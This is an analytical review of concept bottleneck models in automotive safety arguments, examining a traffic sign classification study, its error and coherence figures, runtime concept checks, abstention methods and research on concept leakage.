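Costa de Araujo and colleagues tested the design on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a set of photographs of 43 classes of sign in varied lighting and states of repair. They defined 43 concepts, which matches the number of classes by coincidence, and grouped them into main colour, border colour, shape, number and symbol. Heidemann and colleagues, who also used 43 concepts in these groups, list 4 main colours, 2 border colours, 4 shapes, 8 digits and 25 symbols.

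The concept predictor was EfficientNet V2, a standard image network pretrained on other images. The label predictor was a much smaller network with two hidden layers of 64 units. Costa de Araujo and colleagues trained the two in sequence, passing hard concepts to the label predictor using a threshold of 0.5. For comparison, they trained the same image network to predict the class directly. They repeated the experiment 50 times with different random starting values.

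| Measure (%) | CBM, mean | Plain network, mean | CBM, best | Plain network, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.34 | 99.06 | 98.15 | 99.55 |
| Precision | 96.70 | 98.66 | 97.42 | 99.25 |
| Recall | 95.72 | 98.63 | 97.56 | 99.29 |

Although the difference in mean accuracy is less than two percentage points, the average CBM misclassifies about 336 of the 12,630 test images, compared with about 119 for the average plain network.

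Precision and recall are averages over the 43 classes, so a rare sign counts as much as a common one. The bottleneck lowers recall by 2.9 points but accuracy by only 1.7 points, so the loss is greater on signs with fewer test images. Mean recall on Roadwork signs was about 2 per cent lower with the bottleneck than with the plain network, and the best CBM missed one Roadwork sign.

### Can a safety argument justify the less accurate model?

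Costa de Araujo and colleagues acknowledge the loss and expect that developers can reduce it. They attribute it partly to the hard concepts and partly to a model they had not yet refined, and they note that the gap is narrower between the best runs. Their paper is about what an interpretable model contributes to the argument, and they say performance is not its focus.

This leaves the question open for the model they tested. The best runs are also weak evidence that the gap will close. If developers train 50 models and pick the one with the highest test score, that score is likely to be too high, because the choice favours a model that happened to suit those images. They would need new images to measure that model's accuracy fairly. The knee X-ray results of Koh and colleagues, where a bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, are better evidence.

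A safety case can in principle justify the less accurate model, because it has to show that a system is safe enough, with sufficient confidence, and not that it is the most accurate one available. If the acceptance criterion were 95 per cent accuracy, both average models would pass, and a developer could reasonably prefer the one whose behaviour is easier to examine. At 99 per cent, only the plain network would pass, and the other model's interpretability would not make up for its failure. The study leaves the thresholds open, so it is not possible to say which situation applies.

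A monitor could also make up for the extra errors. Let *e* be the CBM's error rate, *e*₀ the plain network's, and *d* the share of the CBM's errors that the monitor catches in time for the car to respond safely. The CBM does at least as well if

*e*(1 − *d*) ≤ *e*₀, so *d* ≥ 1 − *e*₀/*e*.

With mean error rates of 2.66 and 0.94 per cent, *d* must be at least 0.65. The rules in the concept layer would therefore have to catch about two thirds of all misclassifications to match a plain network with no monitor. The calculation treats all errors as equally serious, but a real safety case would repeat it for missed Roadwork signs.

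Developers may not have to choose between a plain network and a CBM. Burton and Herd mention plausibility checks based on redundant calculations, so a carmaker could use the plain network to classify the sign and run a CBM alongside it as a check. The carmaker would then have to run and assure a second model, and Costa de Araujo and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

Burton and Herd's argument also supports the CBM less than the CBM's place in the tree suggests. They call for an interpretable model only where developers need interpretability to reach sufficient confidence. They think a convincing argument might be possible even for an opaque network if the task is well defined and fairly simple. Classifying standardised traffic signs nearly fits that description.

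### Right labels and right concepts

If the CBM's advantage is that people can follow its reasoning, its concepts and labels should agree. Costa de Araujo and colleagues call this internal coherence and check it by sorting the test images into four groups. They count an image's concepts as correct only if all 43 values are correct.

| | All concepts right | At least one concept wrong |
|---|---|---|
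| **Label right** | 12,288 | 57 |
| **Label wrong** | 0 | 285 |

These figures come from a model with an accuracy of 97.74 per cent, which is neither the mean nor the best result. Concept errors were rare, occurring on 342 images, but the model also got the label wrong on 285 of those images (83 per cent).

An average over individual concepts would hide this. Even if each of the 342 images had ten wrong concepts, more than 99 per cent of all concept values would still be correct. Most concepts are absent from any given sign, and every correctly predicted absence raises the average. A Roadwork sign has 4 of the 43 concepts, so a model that predicted none would still get 39 right.

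Costa de Araujo and colleagues are most concerned about the 57 images for which the model predicted the right label but wrong concepts. In one, it correctly classified a sign marking the end of an 80 km/h limit but predicted a red border, which that sign doesn't have. The error didn't affect the label, and it is useful for a label predictor to tolerate a wrong concept. But anyone who read the concepts to find out why the model chose that label would get a partly false account of the sign. Costa de Araujo and colleagues conclude that many such cases would make the explanations untrustworthy, and that several may call for further safety measures.

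No image had the right concepts and the wrong label, which supports their claim that the model classifies correctly whenever its concepts are correct. The concept predictor was at fault in all 285 misclassifications. The layer shows an investigator which concepts the predictor got wrong but not why, because the predictor is a large image network that is as hard to examine as any other.

### Forty-three codes

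The zero comes from at most 43 separate tests, not 12,288. Costa de Araujo and colleagues assigned concepts to each class of sign rather than to each image, so all Roadwork images have the same string of 43 zeros and ones. When the concepts are all correct, the label predictor receives one of only 43 possible codes, and because it is a fixed function, it always gives the same answer to the same code. If it has learnt which class goes with each code, no image with correct concepts can be given the wrong class, and the count must be zero however many images the test includes.

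An engineer can feed all 43 codes to the label predictor and check every answer, which gives certainty about those inputs instead of a statistical estimate. The label predictor may not need to be a neural network. Heidemann and colleagues used a lookup table that picks the class with the nearest code, which needs no training and is much easier to verify than a network. With their own concept detectors, it reached 96.01 per cent accuracy on hard concepts and 97.66 per cent on soft ones.

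The zero provides no evidence, though, that the concept outputs mean what their names suggest. A concept predictor could ignore concepts altogether, recognise the class as the plain network does, and then write out the code for that class. Its concepts and label would all be right when it recognised the right class, and its code and label would both be wrong when it didn't. With the plain network's mean accuracy, it would produce about 12,511 images with both right, 119 with both wrong, and none in the other two groups. It would score better on internal coherence than the real model, yet its "triangular" output would mean only "one of the classes whose code includes triangular".

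This is an undercutting defeater for the claim that the model uses the intended features, even if every count in the table is correct.

The real model gave the sign for the end of the 80 km/h limit a combination of concepts that matches no class in the benchmark, which the imaginary network could not do because it only writes out codes. But the real model could still rely partly on the class, or on concepts that usually occur together. Costa de Araujo and colleagues suggest that a dark background caused the false red border. The network may instead have learnt to expect a red border around the number 80, because the ordinary 80 km/h sign has one. The study offers no way to decide between these explanations.

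In this benchmark, only the Stop sign is octagonal and only the Stop sign has the stop symbol, so the labels for "octagonal" and "stop" are identical on every image. Training would reward a network that detected only the word and reported it as both concepts just as much as one that also detected the shape. The construction site symbol likewise appears only on Roadwork signs, so its labels are the same as the Roadwork class labels. SR1.6 therefore nearly repeats SR1.1, with the symbol output acting as a second Roadwork detector.

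Concept labels assigned by class are also wrong when part of a sign is hidden. If mud covers the symbol on a Roadwork sign, the label still records a construction site symbol. Training then penalizes a network that reports only visible features and pushes it to infer the symbol from the rest of the image. This may help classification, but it is a problem for a safety argument because the concept output no longer shows whether the feature was visible to the camera.

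To rule this out, developers would need labels for what is visible in each image, or tests that separate a concept from its usual class. For example, they could cover the symbol and check that only the symbol output changes, or put a construction site symbol on a round blue sign, a combination no real sign has. Heidemann and colleagues took a step towards this by training a separate network for each concept, which let them add signs from African, Arabic and Belgian collections, including some from classes that the German benchmark lacks. For the four concepts they tried, mean accuracy on the German test images rose, in one case from 91.05 to 95.52 per cent. But they tested only on German signs, so the gain doesn't show that the detectors would recognise a familiar symbol on an unfamiliar sign.

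Costa de Araujo and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They warn that when concepts are highly correlated, it is hard to tell whether the model has learnt each one, and they say that their method relies on the model learning the concepts properly. They also concede that the concept predictor can still be considered a black box. They mention concept whitening, a technique that aligns a network's internal features with separately learnt concepts, as a possible remedy.

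### From signs to harder tasks

The study was part of AutoDevSafeOps, a three-year German research project on car software. In *MANNHEIM*, the project's final report, Klöss, Bohara and colleagues (2025) repeat two of the sign examples and say that this kind of analysis can improve a safety argument. They also describe a demonstration of the construction zone assistant on a virtual vehicle, which adjusted its path as it drove through roadworks.

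The safety argument depends heavily on its assumptions about inputs. In another experiment from the project, Klöss and colleagues report that a different sign recognition model, trained on simulated street scenes, lost almost 40 per cent of its performance when the simulated conditions changed. Training on the changed conditions brought its accuracy above 90 per cent. A concept layer does not by itself protect against such a change, because its concept predictor also learns from a particular set of images.

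Costa de Araujo and colleagues describe their task as simplified, because the concepts of a traffic sign are easy to define. They expect much more difficulty with pedestrians, whose defining features are subtle, and call for systematic ways to define and label concepts in such cases. The approach is therefore hardest to apply where the specification most needs improvement, whereas an opaque network might be acceptable anyway for standardised signs.

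Burton and Herd also discuss pedestrian recognition and start from the same difficulty, an incomplete understanding of what counts as a pedestrian. They suggest measures such as restricting the environments in which the system may operate, and simplifying the safety requirement so that the car must detect every obstacle, human or not. They do not propose a longer description of pedestrians.

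## How one wrong concept turned a Roadwork sign into a Yield sign

The best CBM of Costa de Araujo and colleagues misclassified only one Roadwork sign, which it labelled Yield. Its concept predictor correctly detected the white main colour, red border and triangular shape, but missed the construction site symbol. Those three concepts with no symbol are exactly the code for Yield, so the label predictor gave the right class for the code it received.

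The triangle on a Yield sign points down, unlike the one on a Roadwork sign. The study's concept list had only one entry for triangles, so the concept predictor could not pass that difference on.

### Rules that the wrong answer obeys

Costa de Araujo and colleagues propose five rules for checking the concept outputs while the car drives. Here are the rules applied to three errors from the study:

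| | Roadwork read as Yield | Priority road read as No entry | Ice warning read as Keep right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one main colour | Obeyed | Broken | Obeyed |
| Exactly one shape | Obeyed | Broken | Obeyed |
| At most one border colour | Obeyed | Obeyed | Obeyed |
| At most three numbers | Obeyed | Obeyed | Obeyed |
| At most three symbols | Obeyed | Obeyed | Obeyed |
| Wrong concepts | 1 | 3 | 7 |

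Only the Priority road error breaks a rule. The model detected none of that sign's three concepts (yellow, white border, square), perhaps because of shadow and an obstruction. Every sign has a main colour and a shape, so a rule can require one of each, but it cannot require a symbol because Yield signs have none.

Developers cannot catch this error by writing stricter rules for the same concepts. The output for the misclassified Roadwork sign is identical to the correct output for a Yield sign, so any check of the concepts that accepts real Yield signs will also accept this error.

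*Dependency Decomposition and a Reject Option for Explainable Models* (Kronenberger and Haselhoff, 2020) describes a stricter check for the same benchmark. The check lists every class that fits the predicted attributes and accepts the model's answer only if it is the only class listed. If fitting means an exact match, the list for the missed Roadwork sign would contain only Yield, and the check would accept the wrong answer. The check could expose the error if the answer came from a network that doesn't use the concepts. The best plain network in the roadwork study missed no Roadwork signs, so its answer would have contradicted the concepts here.

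### Counting wrong concepts does not measure the hazard

The last row of the table gives the Hamming distance between the predicted and true concepts, which is the number of places where the two strings of zeros and ones differ. Costa de Araujo and colleagues propose this distance as a measure of how severe a failure is.

The score is a poor measure of the hazard. The missed Roadwork sign scores 1, the lowest possible for a concept error. The sign for the end of the 80 km/h limit also scores 1, although the model wrongly detected a red border but still chose the right label. The blurred ice warning scores 7, but that error is harmless for the construction zone assistant because there was no Roadwork sign to miss.

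The Hamming distance does help developers find poor images. Costa de Araujo and colleagues attribute the distance of 7 to poor image quality, and sorting a test set by distance would bring such images to the top. But someone who reviewed only the top of the list would not reach the misclassified Roadwork sign. A measure of severity would have to start from the two classes that were confused and how the car's response to them differs. Computing the Hamming distance also requires the true concepts, so developers can do it on labelled images but not on the road.

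### How far apart the codes are

Developers can learn more from the Hamming distance between the codes of two classes, which is the number of places where the codes differ. Dietterich and Bakiri, in *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes*, apply it to classifiers that predict a string of bits and then choose the class with the nearest code. Turning one code into another takes an error in every place where they differ. If all the codes are at least *d* apart, between 1 and *d* − 1 errors therefore always produce an output that matches no class, which a check can flag. With at most (*d* − 1)/2 errors, rounded down, the true code is still the nearest, so the classifier chooses the right class.

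| Smallest distance between codes | Errors a check always detects | Errors the nearest code always corrects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 6 | 3 |

Dietterich and Bakiri warn that codes made of meaningful features tend to have very low distances, because people often add a feature just to separate two classes. In their example for handwritten digits, the codes for 4 and 5 differ only in whether the digit contains a curve open to the left. Similarly, the codes for Roadwork and Yield differ only in the construction site symbol. They also give a 15-bit digit code with a distance of 7, but they chose its bits to separate the classes rather than for their meaning. A concept layer loses some of this protection against errors in exchange for outputs that people can read.

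A large distance protects only against errors that are fairly independent, and the concept outputs clearly do not fail independently. Misclassifying the blurred ice warning took seven errors at once. If each concept were independently wrong on 1 per cent of images, those seven errors would coincide about once in 100 trillion images, yet they did so in a test set of 12,630. The wrong outputs were also consistent with each other, since blue, round and an arrow to the bottom right describe a Keep right sign.

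For this reason Dietterich and Bakiri want the columns of a code to differ from each other as well as the rows. The octagon and the stop symbol have identical labels, so their columns are the same. The two concepts add 2 to the distance between Stop and every other sign, but a network that has learned them as one feature will probably get both wrong at once.

Other ways of choosing concepts can overlook the dangerous confusions. *Providing Error Detection for Deep Learning Image Classifiers Using Self-Explainability*, a 2022 paper that uses the same benchmark, ranks concepts by importance and by how little they resemble each other, and puts the round shape first. It considers only concepts that help explain at least two classes, so the construction site symbol would not qualify.

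### Splitting the triangle in two

The first concept list of Heidemann and colleagues had a single triangle concept. Yield was at distance 1 from 14 of the 15 triangular warning signs, and at distance 2 from Children crossing, which has two symbols. They then replaced the triangle concept with two, one for a triangle pointing up and one for a triangle pointing down. This added two differences between Yield and every warning sign, so the distances rose to 3 and 4.

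They tested the change without images, by flipping a small random share of the true concept labels and passing the result to several simple label predictors. With the single triangle, accuracy on Yield fell noticeably faster than on other classes as errors increased. The codes make this likely, since a false report of any one of 14 symbols turns Yield into a warning sign. Training the label predictors on labels with 5 per cent errors made most classes more robust but barely helped Yield, and sometimes made it worse. Splitting the triangle made Yield much more robust and hardly affected the other classes. However, random flips are independent of each other, so the test is weak evidence about blurred photographs.

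Heidemann and colleagues call their set of separate concept networks a modular concept model. The networks' average accuracy was 97.55 per cent, giving equal weight to images with and without the concept. The weakest, for the arrow to the bottom left, reached 83.33 per cent. They then compared three ways of turning the outputs into a class:

| Class accuracy (%) | Hard concepts | Soft concepts |
|---|---|---|
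| Nearest code | 96.01 | 97.66 |
| Decision tree | 96.27 | 96.10 |
| Random forest | 96.53 | 97.04 |

Retraining four of the 44 networks with signs from other countries raised the best accuracy from 97.66 to 97.83 per cent, or about 21 more correct images. Heidemann and colleagues chose these four partly for their low scores on the test images and measured the gain on the same images, so the reported gain may be slightly too high. The greater benefit for a safety case may be that the other 40 networks did not change, so developers can keep their evidence about them and repeat only the tests of the four retrained networks and of the whole classifier.

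### The same error with the new code

Suppose the new model also misses the construction site symbol. Its output is white, red border, upward triangle and no symbol, which matches no class. The five original rules would still accept this output, but developers can now add a rule that every upward triangle must have a symbol. With a single concept for all triangles, the equivalent rule would have rejected every Yield sign.

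The new code lets the system flag the error but not correct it. The output is at distance 2 from Yield and distance 1 from both Roadwork and 13 other warning signs. A classifier that must name the nearest class would have to pick one of these 14 arbitrarily. The system could instead treat the result as "some warning sign" and ask the driver to take over, but it would then make unnecessary requests at the other 13 kinds of sign.

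Soft concepts can break the tie. Say the symbol's score is 0.4, just under the threshold of 0.5, and all the other outputs are certain and correct. Adding up the differences between scores and codes gives these distances:

| Distance to | Single triangle | Two triangles |
|---|---|---|
| Roadwork | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Yield | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Any other warning sign with one symbol | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The single triangle still leads to Yield, while the two triangles lead to Roadwork. This works only because the network gave the correct symbol a higher score than the others.

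The new code does not protect against swapped concepts. If the model misses the construction site symbol and detects a pedestrian instead, the two errors produce the valid code for another warning sign, which both the rules and the exact-match check accept.

### From concept errors to class errors

If concept *i* of the four on a Roadwork sign has recall *r*ᵢ, the share of Roadwork signs on which all four are right is at least

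1 − [(1 − *r*₁) + (1 − *r*₂) + (1 − *r*₃) + (1 − *r*₄)].

If four concepts each have a recall of 0.99, their joint recall is at least 0.96, whether or not the errors are independent. Independent errors would give 0.99⁴, or about 0.961, so assuming independence hardly matters here. To guarantee a joint recall of 0.99, each concept would need a recall of 0.9975.

Independence matters much more when several errors must coincide. With the split triangle, an exact confusion of Roadwork with Yield takes three errors: a missed symbol, a missed upward triangle and a false downward triangle. If each has a 1 per cent chance and they are independent, the chance of this confusion is one in a million. Without independence, all three could occur on the same images, and the chance is only guaranteed to be no more than 1 per cent, the same limit as with the single triangle. A safety case that relies on the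 greater code distance therefore also needs evidence of how often these errors occur together.

The four recall values also leave out false reports. The whole code is right only if the other 39 concepts in the original list stay off. If each of the 43 outputs is right on 99 per cent of Roadwork signs, the whole code is guaranteed to be right on only 57 per cent of them. The true figure could be far higher, and developers with labelled images can measure it by counting how often the whole code is right. A requirement on that count would be easier to defend than a bound built from separate thresholds, though the thresholds would still help developers find which concept to improve.

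### Refusing to classify doubtful codes

A model can also decline to answer when its concepts are uncertain. In *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards*, Joren, Marx and Ustun (2024) calculate the label predictor's answer for every combination of concepts and weight each answer by the combination's probability. If the symbol on a white triangle with a red border has a probability of 40 per cent, the original roadwork code gives Roadwork 40 per cent and Yield 60 per cent. A system that requires 90 per cent confidence would abstain.

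The safeguard then selects a concept for a person to confirm. For a concept with probability *q*, the expected gain from asking is *q*(1 − *q*) times the squared difference between the answers with and without it. For the construction site symbol this is 0.4 × 0.6 × 1² = 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25, so the symbol is the right one to ask about. A driver approaching roadworks probably doesn't have time to answer such a question, though a radiologist might.

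Joren and colleagues assume that the probabilities are accurate and that the concepts are independent given the image. The second assumption is doubtful for a blurred sign. The image might show either an ice warning or a Keep right sign, but the calculation would also assign some probability to a triangle with a Keep right arrow, which is not a real sign.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025) apply conformal prediction to the distances between images and learned class codes. They use a separate set of calibration images to find the distance within which 95 per cent of images lie from their correct code. For a new image, the model returns every class whose code is within that distance and rejects the image if there are none. This guarantees that the returned set contains the right class at least 95 per cent of the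 time on average, provided that the new images come from the same source as the calibration images.

On bird photographs, the model rejected 53.3 per cent of the images, returning an empty set for each. An empty set cannot contain the right class, so the 95 per cent guarantee cannot have held there. Zhang and colleagues note that accuracy was much lower on the bird test images than on the training images, which suggests that the condition about the source failed in practice. On skin lesions, the model rejected nothing, but its answers contained an average of 3.38 of the five possible diagnoses.

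Rejecting single concepts is another option. Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues (2026), in *ReCAP*, discard a concept value when repeated runs of the network, with parts switched off at random, vary too much. They report the first three columns of figures below for five medical benchmarks, and the last column follows from them:

| Images | Concept error before (%) | Error among values kept (%) | Values kept (%) | Wrong values that still pass (%) |
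|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina photographs | 18.32 | 10.99 | 70.36 | 42 |
| Breast ultrasound | 23.25 | 9.60 | 59.58 | 25 |
| Skin lesions | 20.62 | 13.70 | 84.38 | 56 |
| Knee X-rays | 6.80 | 2.38 | 79.82 | 28 |
| Blood cells | 8.23 | 2.74 | 75.86 | 25 |

The filter makes the remaining concepts more reliable, but between a quarter and just over half of the wrong values still pass because the network is confident about them. The full method also queries concepts one at a time and stops early. Averaged over the five benchmarks, 9.6 per cent of its correct diagnoses relied on at least one wrong concept, compared with 27.1 per cent for the strongest earlier method. Part of that reduction comes from using about two concepts per diagnosis instead of nearly five. A sign classifier can't leave out a concept if it is the only one that distinguishes Roadwork from Yield.

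Confident errors are the main weakness of all these methods. Costa de Araujo and colleagues show only the thresholded concepts for the missed Roadwork sign, not the underlying scores. If the symbol scored 0.4, a safeguard could have caught the error, but if it scored 0.01, the output was a near-perfect Yield code.

Comparing several models may expose some of these errors. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure how much independently trained detectors disagree about each concept. To identify the concept behind a doubtful decision, they fix one concept at the detectors' average and measure how far the uncertainty about the class falls. They warn that a model's confidence in its labels can be well calibrated even when its concepts are unreliable. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept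 Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a system that abstains when similarly accurate CBMs disagree, and reports that such disagreement is a more precise signal than repeated sampling from one model. But detectors trained on the same images can share a mistake.

The right response also depends on why the model is uncertain. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) separates disagreement within the model, which more training data might reduce, from ambiguity in the input, which calls for human review. The paper tests this only on text. For road signs, the method would distinguish an unfamiliar symbol from one covered in mud.

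*ReCBM* (2026) proposes using related concepts to repair an uncertain one instead of rejecting it. That seems risky for the Roadwork sign, because a white triangle with a red border can contain many different symbols. A repaired concept is also partly a guess from the rest of the sign, so it is weaker evidence that the camera recorded the symbol.

A check for invalid codes also works only if the concept predictor produces an invalid code when it is wrong. *What You See Is What You Certify* (2026) tested this on a larger traffic sign dataset by keeping 49 of 244 concept codes out of training. A jointly trained CBM certified its readings as reliable for 42 per cent of the signs with unseen codes, and 99.8 per cent of those certified readings were wrong. On codes seen in training, all the models certified 94 to 97 per cent of signs, with an error rate of about 1 per cent.

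The same study tested a detector that identifies a sign's content from a grey image, so it cannot infer the symbol from the colours. When the researchers used colour images instead, the error rate among certified signs with unseen codes rose to 81.4 per cent. They also varied the training images differently for the two versions, so colour may not account for the whole increase.

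## Bird and knee X-ray models: do concept units measure what their names say?

The roadwork study left open whether its concept predictor detected the named features or inferred them from the class. Much of the research on this question uses the bird photograph and knee X-ray datasets with which Koh and colleagues introduced the CBM in 2020. Each X-ray has its own concept labels, while all birds of a species share one set, a difference that also matters for traffic signs.

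### The results of 2020

The knee dataset has 36,369 X-rays and ten graded concepts. The bird dataset has 11,788 photographs and 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. The original bird labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with the majority label for each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow got the label "black wings", even if its wings were out of view.

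| Model | Knee grade error | Knee concept error | Species error (%) | Bird attribute error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0 | 3.4 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3 | 3.4 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9 | 3.1 |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5 | 9.3 |

The knee figures are root mean square errors. The standard network's concept errors come from linear detectors fitted after it was trained, so training with concepts made the concepts much easier to read out.

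An attribute error of 3.1 per cent still means about 3.5 wrong attributes per photograph. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) repeated the bird experiment and counted a photograph's concepts as correct only if all 112 were right. A joint model with the concept weight that Koh and colleagues had used for birds, 0.01, got all 112 right on only 0.1 per cent of photographs but named the species correctly on 82.1 per cent, so almost every correct species prediction came with at least one wrong attribute.

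Interventions improved predictions on both datasets, though the gain on birds was large only after corrections to several groups of attributes. Independent training gave the best results when a person supplied the true concepts, but slightly worse results on knees without this help. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic because the simulated experts never made a mistake.

Koh and colleagues also tested whether concepts protect a model against a misleading background. They pasted each species onto its own kind of scene for training and shuffled the scenes for testing. The standard network's species error rose to 62.7 per cent, against 48.2 per cent for the joint and independent bottleneck models. Several species share each attribute, so it appears against several backgrounds and is less closely tied to any one background. This is evidence for the concept layer, although they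 do not expect the result to hold for every set of concepts or every change in the images.

### How a score can carry the class

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) defines concept leakage as

*I*(*y*; *ĉ* | *c*) = *H*(*y* | *c*) − *H*(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*).

Here *y* is the class, *c* the true concepts and *ĉ* the predicted ones. *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the class given the true concepts, and the second is the uncertainty given both the true and predicted concepts. If the predictions contain no information beyond the true concepts, the difference is zero.

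Havasi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier that must tell cats from dogs using only "fur" and "tail". Suppose every animal has both, and the model gives these scores:

| | Fur | Tail |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Dog | 0.90 | 0.95 |

If cats and dogs are equally common, the true concepts leave one bit of uncertainty about the label. The scores remove it, because the label predictor can output "cat" whenever fur scores higher than tail. The leakage is therefore 1 bit, even though every concept is correct at a threshold of 0.5. If the pattern held on only 90 per cent of images, the leakage would be about 0.53 bits.

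Joint training rewards this pattern. If the model scored both concepts at 0.95 for every animal, the concept loss (cross-entropy, in natural logarithms) would be 0.103 per image. The pattern in the table raises it to 0.157, but with a concept weight of 0.01 this adds only 0.0005 to the total loss, while the class loss can fall from 0.693, the value for guessing, to almost zero.

Because of this pattern, a correct intervention can also produce the wrong class. If a person confirms that a dog has fur and sets the fur score to 1, that score now exceeds the tail score and the model predicts "cat".

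In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) looked for this effect in the knee X-rays. They trained models with a single concept in the bottleneck and compared them with an "oracle" that predicted the grade from the true value of that concept. The grade is hard to predict from any single concept, so the models should have done about as badly as the oracle.

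| Knee grade error | One concept (range over the ten) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Oracle | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model predicted the grade almost as well with one concept as with ten, so its single concept output must have carried much more information about the grade than its name suggests. The concept labels described individual X-rays, so labelling by class cannot explain this.

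Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that independent training might be the only way to keep the concepts' meaning. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that soft scores leak even in sequential training, where the concept predictor never receives the class error. The task was to tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always false and a label predictor given their true values could only guess. With soft scores, the label predictor reached 69 per cent accuracy. A score for "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between 4s and other digits, and that distance also carries some information about which other digit it is.

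A missing concept makes leakage worse. In another test, the class depended on whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the concept list covered only two of them. Those two determine the class unless they disagree, which happens half the time, so a model that uses only those two concepts cannot exceed 75 per cent accuracy. Jointly trained CBMs exceeded 90 per cent. A safety engineer might take this accuracy as proof that the concept list is complete, even though it depended on information the list omits.

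### What hard concepts cost, and what they leave open

With hard concepts, where each score is rounded to 0 or 1, both animals in the example become (1, 1), and the label predictor can only guess. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) confirmed this on artificial datasets whose concepts had no bearing on the class. Accuracy was still high with soft scores but fell to near 50 per cent with hard ones, as expected from guessing.

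This lowers accuracy, as in the traffic sign study. Havasi and colleagues traced the loss to two causes. The concept list may be incomplete, or the predictor may score each concept separately and so fail to rule out combinations that do not occur, such as fur with scales. To address the second problem, they predicted the concepts one after another, with each prediction taking the earlier ones into account.

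| Model, bird photographs | All 112 attributes right (%) | Species right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint, concept weight 0.1 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| Hard | 68.0 | 79.5 |
| Hard, attributes predicted in turn | 81.4 | 81.7 |

The last model recovers most of the lost accuracy but takes roughly twice as long to train as the plain hard model. Its two figures are almost equal, which would also happen if the model recognised the species and then output that species' attributes. Because every bird of a species has the same labels, the result cannot show whether the model does this or detects the attributes in each image.

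Havasi and colleagues addressed incomplete concept lists by adding a side channel of extra, unnamed concepts. This closed the accuracy gap, but it means a decision can depend on features nobody has named. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) classifies connections that carry unconstrained image information past the concepts as a direct route for leakage. Developers can average out the side channel at prediction time and accept lower accuracy. They can also use the side channel to estimate completeness, *I*(*y*; *c*) / *I*(*y*; *c*, *x*), which is the share of the available information about the class that the named concepts contain. A value well below 1 would be a defeater for the claim that the specification is complete.

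Hard concepts can still leak the class through their errors. Suppose the model reports "no tail" for every dog. The outputs are now (1, 1) for cats and (1, 0) for dogs, which again reveals the class, with only one value in four wrong. With 112 attributes, the share of wrong values could be much smaller, since eight yes-or-no values are enough to distinguish 200 species. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information soft scores add to the hard values, so this kind of leakage would not count.

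Whether a model can exploit such errors depends on its training. In independent training, the label predictor is trained only on true concepts, so it cannot learn what a particular error means. The roadwork sign model used hard concepts but was trained sequentially, so its label predictor could have learned that certain wrong codes usually come from a certain sign.

Mahinpei and colleagues also tested meaningless concepts, made by dividing the space of digit images at random. Hard values for 100 of these concepts were enough to predict whether a digit was odd or even with 78.3 per cent accuracy, and soft values raised this to 92.4 per cent. High class accuracy therefore doesn't show that the concepts mean anything. Concept whitening, the remedy mentioned in the roadwork study, did not solve the problem, because Mahinpei and colleagues could still predict each concept from outputs assigned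 to others after whitening.

*Learn to explain yourself, when you can* (Lockhart, Magazzeni and Veloso, 2022) combines hard concepts with independent training and lets the model abstain from giving concepts when it is unsure of them. When it abstains, the model predicts the class directly from the image. A safety case could not use concept evidence for those images, which may well be the difficult ones.

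### Leakage scores and their blind spots

The formal definition is hard to apply because it involves all the concepts at once. *CBM-Bench*, an evaluation suite from November 2026, uses a simpler score for each concept:

CTL*ᵢ* = max(0, [*I*(*ĉᵢ*; *y*) − *I*(*cᵢ*; *y*)] / *H*(*y*)).

This concept-to-label leakage is the extra information that one predicted concept gives about the class, as a share of the total information about the class. *CBM-Bench* (2026) reports the average over concepts. It also measures purity, which is high when each true concept matches one output clearly better than it matches the others. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses a more practical method. It trains one simple classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted ones. If the second performs better, it treats the difference as leakage.

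A low score can mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated CTL for four designs, training each once:

| Design | CTL |
|---|---|
| CBM | 0.0523 |
| CEM, which represents each concept by a vector | 0.0982 |
| ProbCBM, which adds uncertainty to such vectors | 0.1084 |
| ECBM | 0.0017 |

ECBM has the best score because it predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts, so nothing needs to leak into them. CEM's higher figure fits the argument in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) that vectors have more room for unintended information and can make a model less interpretable than an ordinary CBM.

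CTL can also miss information spread over several concepts. Suppose the fur and tail scores are each 0.90 or 0.95, equally often for both cats and dogs, but the two scores always match for cats and always differ for dogs. Neither score alone helps tell the animals apart, so CTL is zero, even though the two scores together identify the animal.

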